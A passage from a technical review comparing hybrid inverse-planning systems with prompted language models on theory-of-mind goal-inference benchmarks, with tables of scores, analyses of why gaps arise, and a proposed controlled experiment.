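| LIMP, MuMA-ToM | Video, text | Sampled frames, text | GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro for video | Answer options | GPT-4o | +26.0 | 900 |
| NIPE, game show | Text | Text | GPT-3.5 | Researchers | GPT-4 | +0.27 r | 18 |
| LIRAS, grid puzzles | Pictures read square by square, text | Whole pictures, text | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | o3 | +0.14 r | 9 sets of ratings |
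| LAIP, restaurants | Text | Text | GPT-4o | Language model | GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | +0.68 r | 10 |
| AutoToM, MMToM-QA | Fused text | Fused text | GPT-4o | Answer options, language model for the rest | GPT-4o | +39.0 | 600 |
| AutoToM, MMToM-QA | Fused text | Fused text | GPT-5.2 | Answer options, language model for the rest | GPT-5.2, thinking | +3.0 | 600 |
| ThoughtTracing, MMToM-QA | Fused text | Fused text | GPT-5.2 | Language model | GPT-5.2 | +3.0 | 600 |
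| AutoToM, grid questions | Transcript | Picture | Gemini 3 Flash | Answer options, language model for the rest | Gemini 3 Flash | −21.0 | 300 |

In five of the rows, the hybrid and direct prompting use the same text and the same main language model. Four of those five report results on MMToM-QA, yet their gaps range from 3 to 39 points, so the size of the gap depends heavily on the hybrid and the model.

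A large gap can be reliable even when the test has few items. CLIPS was tested on only 30 problems, but its lead over GPT-4V is almost five times the standard error. AutoToM's 3-point lead over GPT-5.2 in thinking mode isn't reliable even with 600 questions.

### Four explanations of the gaps

The hybrids may have done better because they had better input. Jin and colleagues tested this on MMToM-QA by giving GPT-4 written captions in place of the video frames. It scored 56.2%, compared with 44.0% for GPT-4V with frames, so clearer input could account for about 12 of the 33 points by which BIP-ALM led GPT-4V. But even with captions, GPT-4 correctly answered only 1 of the 75 questions like Mary's.

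The scores for video and text separately also suggest that missing information wasn't the main problem:

| Input | Humans | BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | GPT-4V or GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 68.9 | 61.2 | 46.0 |
| Text only | 82.5 | 70.5 | 48.0 |
| Both | 93.0 | 76.7 | 44.0 |

People and BIP-ALM did better with more information, but the prompted models didn't, as one would expect if they were applying a wrong rule to whatever they received. In the AutoToM rows on MMToM-QA, both kinds of system read the same text, so differences in input can't explain those gaps. In CLIPS, differences in input remain a serious possible explanation because GPT-4V didn't receive the map.

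The list of candidate goals is a weaker explanation, because the prompted models usually saw the same list. But a hybrid has to evaluate every candidate, while a prompted model can choose one immediately. GPT-5.4's score on MMToM-QA rose from 48.7% to 63.3% when Qian and colleagues told it to assume each answer in turn, so some of a hybrid's advantage may come simply from evaluating every candidate.

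The list of candidate goals matters more for whether the results would carry over to a real home. If all the candidates have equal priors and the evidence favours the true goal by 20 to 1 over each alternative, the true goal gets a probability of 0.95 when there are two candidates. With the 368 possible goals of the fridge chore in the AutoToM experiment, it gets 20 ÷ (20 + 367), or 0.05. A hybrid that does well on two-option questions may therefore need far more evidence, or a much better prior, to be useful in a home.

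A third possibility is that hybrids simply use more computation. MindZero (Zhang et al.) reports how much computation each method uses, which allows a comparison within one model family. The table shows trillions of operations per question and the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-235B on MMToM-QA and for its vision version on the grid questions.

| Method | MMToM-QA: operations | MMToM-QA: accuracy | Grid: operations | Grid: accuracy |
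|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 80 | 54.5 | 22 | 39.3 |
| Thinking | 2,663 | 54.0 | 1,768 | 44.3 |
| ThoughtTracing | 2,098 | 59.8 | 170 | 53.0 |
| AutoToM | 390 | 67.5 | 1,090 | 44.7 |

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM had the best score with much less computation than thinking or ThoughtTracing, so computation alone doesn't explain its lead with this model. On the grid, no method did clearly better than guessing, however much computation it used. With GPT-5.2, thinking scored nearly as well as AutoToM, but the same calculation isn't possible because OpenAI hasn't published that model's size.

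AutoToM takes about five times as much computation as a direct prompt here, so a fair alternative would be to ask the model five times and take the majority answer. Voting helps only where the model is usually right. If the five answers were independent, voting would raise a 60% chance of answering a question correctly to 68%, but it would reduce a 4% chance, like GPT-4V's on questions about an opened and closed container, to almost zero.

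The remaining explanation is better inference. The strongest evidence for it is that removing only the inference step lowered LIMP's score by about 21 points and LIRAS's average correlation from 0.77 to 0.24. But a hybrid's inference involves both predicting behaviour under each hypothesis and combining the predictions outside the language model. In the LAIP experiment, GPT-4o got most of the benefit just from being told to reason in the right order, which a reasoning model could learn to do by itself.

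### When the person in the test is a planner

In most of these experiments, a program controls the person being observed. The program is a planner in MMToM-QA, in MindZero's tasks and in the household chores that AutoToM helped with. In *MuMA-ToM*, the two people's actions and speech come from GOMA, a method that combines planning with a language model. LIMP then uses a language model to estimate how probable that speech is, so the benchmark and this hybrid method depend on similar models of conversation.

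When a planning program generates the person's actions, a hybrid that assumes rational planning already has the right model of that person, while a prompted language model has to infer from the scene that the person never wastes time or forgets anything. Finetuning on the same simulator, as BIP-ALM and MindZero did, fits the hybrid even more closely to the person's behavior.

The match can be very close, as in MindZero's grid, where the simulated person's moves follow a Boltzmann distribution with a temperature of 0.01 (β = 100), so they almost always take a shortest path. To imitate human error, Zhang and colleagues replaced 15% of the actions with random ones during evaluation.

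An observer that assumed a β of 100 and no random actions would do very badly here. If a random step left the person 2 steps worse off than the best move, the observer would give that step a probability of about exp(−200) under the true goal, and would practically rule that goal out. An observer that accounted for random actions would give the step a probability of about 0.03, assuming five possible moves, and one or two ordinary steps could offset it.

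Random errors like these are also easy to deal with because each one is independent of the last, while real mistakes are often connected. Someone who has forgotten where the forks are may search three wrong drawers in a row, and each search looks like evidence for the same wrong goal.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly protected CLIPS against wrong assumptions about rationality by averaging over many values of β. However, they used a different prior over β in each environment, and chose the prior for the household problems to match the less efficient actions there. This is reasonable modelling, but it gave CLIPS information about the person that no prompted model received.

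### Results with real people

Prompted models also tend to overestimate how rational people are. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, with a large dataset of human decisions. In both simulating and predicting people's choices, the models gave answers closer to expected value theory than to what people did.

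Under expected value theory, people choose the option with the highest average payoff. For example, a 50% chance of £100 is worth £50 on average, so the theory predicts that people will prefer it to a certain £45, but many people would take the £45.

Liu and colleagues also had the models infer things about people from their decisions. These inferences correlated highly with those of human observers, because human observers also assume that other people are rational. A system can therefore agree with human judges about what someone wants even when both are wrong.

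This affects how to interpret the experiments that use human ratings, such as those on LIRAS, LAIP's predecessors in the food-truck studies, and LaBToM. Assuming rationality helps a system match the ratings, even when it would make the system less accurate about real people's goals. The bias can also affect AutoToM, LIMP and LAIP, because they get their action probabilities from language models.

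The earlier example with two goals illustrates the effect of assuming the wrong β. If the true β is 0.5, the probability that A is the goal after one step to the right is 0.73. An observer that assumes a β of 2 reports 0.98. It picks the same goal and is wrong 27% of the time, but its reported probability implies an error rate of 2%. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal this, but a robot that acts only above a high confidence threshold would act too soon.

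Jin and colleagues also ran a test in which three real people controlled the character, which offers more direct evidence. In each cell, the first number is the score on the main test, with simulated people, and the second is the score with real people.

| Method | Video and text | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 75.3 → 76.6 | 71.7 → 62.6 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 76.7 → 77.0 | 70.5 → 67.9 |
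| GPT-4V or GPT-4 | 44.0 → 48.9 | 48.0 → 50.9 |

On the 120 questions about real people, BIP-ALM kept its lead with video. With text alone, the lead of the GPT-J version over GPT-4 fell from about 24 points to 12. With so few questions, each new score has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the drop may be due to chance. The same procedure generated the questions for both sets. It selects moments that fit one of the seven question types, so it probably missed many of the moments when a participant did something strange.

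Of these experiments, only MindZero's study with 12 students had a helper assist live people. But MindZero doesn't calculate likelihoods while it helps, and none of the hybrids in the first table has helped a live person, who might change their mind, take a break or respond to what the helper does.

### Three meanings of sample efficiency

Researchers sometimes describe inverse planning as more sample-efficient than learning from data. This can mean that the system needs fewer labelled training examples, that it identifies the goal after seeing fewer actions, or that it uses knowledge written by people in place of data.

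For labelled examples, the best comparison is on MMToM-QA:

| System | Training data for the task | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | None | None | 83.0 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 7B | 20,000 samples from 1,000 videos | Goals and beliefs | 76.7 |
| MindZero with Llama 3.2 3B | 4,866 examples from 953 episodes | None | 77.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reinforcement learning | About 480 questions | Correct answers | 83.3 |

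The last row comes from *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. A 7B model trained on about 480 labelled questions matched the score of AutoToM running on GPT-4o, though the training and test questions may have shared videos. AutoToM did much worse when it ran on the same 7B model, so it reduces the need for labelled data only if a strong backend model is available. The backend model's training data is enormous, but it counts equally for both methods when they use the same model.

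Jin et al. and Zhang et al. each report results for only one training set size, so their experiments don't measure sample efficiency in this sense. That would require training each system on, say, 100, 500 and 2,000 examples and comparing how performance changes as the number of examples grows.

The number of observed actions matters most for an assistant. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and each action favours the true one by 2 to 1. After five actions, an observer with the right probabilities assigns the true goal a probability above 0.95. If a language model's scores are too close together and favour the true goal by only 1.2 to 1, reaching the same confidence takes 17 actions, and the person may have finished by then.

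Three of the experiments partly measured this. The experiment with the forerunner of CLIPS showed how much an instruction reveals before anyone has moved. In the CLIPS grid puzzles, the version that used the human's moves but not the instruction produced plans 15% longer than standard CLIPS did, because it had to wait for evidence that the instruction would have provided at once.

Zhang and colleagues tracked the accuracy of goal guesses throughout each task. In the gridworld, MindZero's accuracy rose steadily, while the prompted models' accuracy stayed low until near the end. This shows that training on behaviour can speed up inference, but not whether explicit calculation does, because the comparison included neither AutoToM nor ThoughtTracing.

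All the hybrids use some hand-written knowledge, but no experiment measured how much a system needs. For the household problems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues derived a formula by hand for the minimum remaining cost, based on the number of items and movements still needed, because their general planner had been either too slow or too unstable. For CLIPS, they also chose which actions people tend to mention, though they note that a system could learn this from a corpus.

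Qian and colleagues' rules for MMToM-QA are the extreme case of researchers supplying the knowledge themselves. The rules need no training examples or language model, but they would be useless for almost any other task. So when a hybrid needs little data, it is worth asking how much of its knowledge the researchers supplied and how much of that they would have to change for a new task.

### Are question-answering tests broken?

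Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken because they don't directly test how a language model adapts to new partners. The benchmarks mostly copy tests designed for humans. We can usually expect a person who correctly says where Sally will look in a false-belief test to act on that knowledge too. Riemer and colleagues consider it a fallacy to expect the same of language models, which are known to reason inconsistently from one question to the next.

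Riemer and colleagues distinguish between literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, and functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to them rationally. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, predicting rock takes literal theory of mind and playing paper takes functional theory of mind. They found that many open models did well at the literal kind but struggled with the functional kind, even when the partner's behaviour was very simple.

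*Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs* (2025) makes a related criticism from human-computer interaction. It argues that tests for models have inherited and worsened the weaknesses of the original human tests, and calls for interactive evaluations that consider users' needs and experiences.

The MindZero results support this criticism, since the version with the best score on MMToM-QA gave the least help in the household. The criticism applies somewhat less to a hybrid like CLIPS, which uses the same probabilities to report a goal and to choose an action. But correct probabilities can still lead to bad help if the planner is poor.

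The best argument for keeping question-answering tests is that they isolate the system's guess about the goal. When a helper fails, the cause may be a wrong guess, a bad plan or guesses that change too often, as happened to GPT-5.2 in the gridworld. Questions also let researchers compare systems with people on the same problem and find specific faults. Questions like Mary's revealed the prompted models' most persistent mistake.

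These advantages depend on the quality of the questions. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* audited benchmarks and flagged those where a simple rule beat the baseline (random guessing or always giving the most common answer) by at least 20 points. Questions that require only tracking events were the most vulnerable to such rules, while questions about intentions were less so. The paper describes the flagged benchmarks as acceptable for evaluation and harmful only for training. That seems too lenient for Hi-ToM, where a one-line rule correctly answers 95% of the questions.

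*Machine Theory of Mind Needs Machine Validation*, by Soubki and Rambow, surveyed 16 studies that measured theory of mind in language models. Almost all had checked their tests for problems that a person would notice, but fewer than half had checked for patterns that only a machine might exploit. None of the studies that checked for such patterns found a model that outperformed people.

### Who ran the comparisons

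Nearly all the comparisons come from the teams that built the hybrids, and these teams overlap. Chuanyang Jin and Tianmin Shu co-wrote the papers on MMToM-QA, MuMA-ToM, AutoToM and MindZero. Joshua Tenenbaum, an author of the 2009 and 2017 studies of inverse planning, also worked on CLIPS, NIPE, BIP-ALM and ThoughtTracing. This is normal in a small field, and the papers report many results unfavourable to their own methods. But researchers spend months improving their own system and often test the baseline with a single prompt.

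The few outside tests gave conflicting results. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, AutoToM raised the score of a 7B Qwen model on MuMA-ToM by 15.8 points. In Liao and colleagues' tests, it lowered the scores of two 8B models on the same benchmark. The backend models differ, and the set-ups may too, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Each team was also presenting its own rival method.

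### A comparison that would separate the explanations

MindZero's grid would be a good place for a controlled experiment. It has only 28 possible goals, so a planner can calculate the exact posterior, and every scene is available as both a picture and a transcript. The researchers would use one strong reasoning model throughout and test it in six ways:

1. a direct prompt with the picture
2. a direct prompt with the transcript
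3. the transcript, with as many tokens for reasoning or voting as the hybrid uses
4. the same number of tokens, with an instruction to predict the person's moves under each goal before comparing them
5. the same kind of predictions, made in separate calls and combined by a program
6. probabilities from a planner, combined by the same program

Each step changes one main thing. Comparing 1 with 2 shows the effect of better input, 2 with 3 the effect of more computation, 3 with 4 the effect of the order of reasoning, and 4 with 5 the effect of the outside calculation. The last step replaces the language model's estimates with a planner's.

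Running all six methods with two answer options and then with all 28 goals would show how much the results depend on a short list. To test the effect of the match between the person and the model, researchers would repeat the experiment with a planner, with a simulated person who forgets where things are, and with recordings of real people pursuing assigned goals. If methods 5 and 6 had a smaller lead with the real people than with the planner, part of their lead with the planner must have come from the match.

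The experiment would need more questions than most existing ones. If exactly one of the two methods is right on a quarter of the questions, researchers would need about 2,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. MMToM-QA has 600. A program can easily generate that many grids. Recordings of real people are more expensive, but about 190 independent questions would be enough to detect a 10-point difference.
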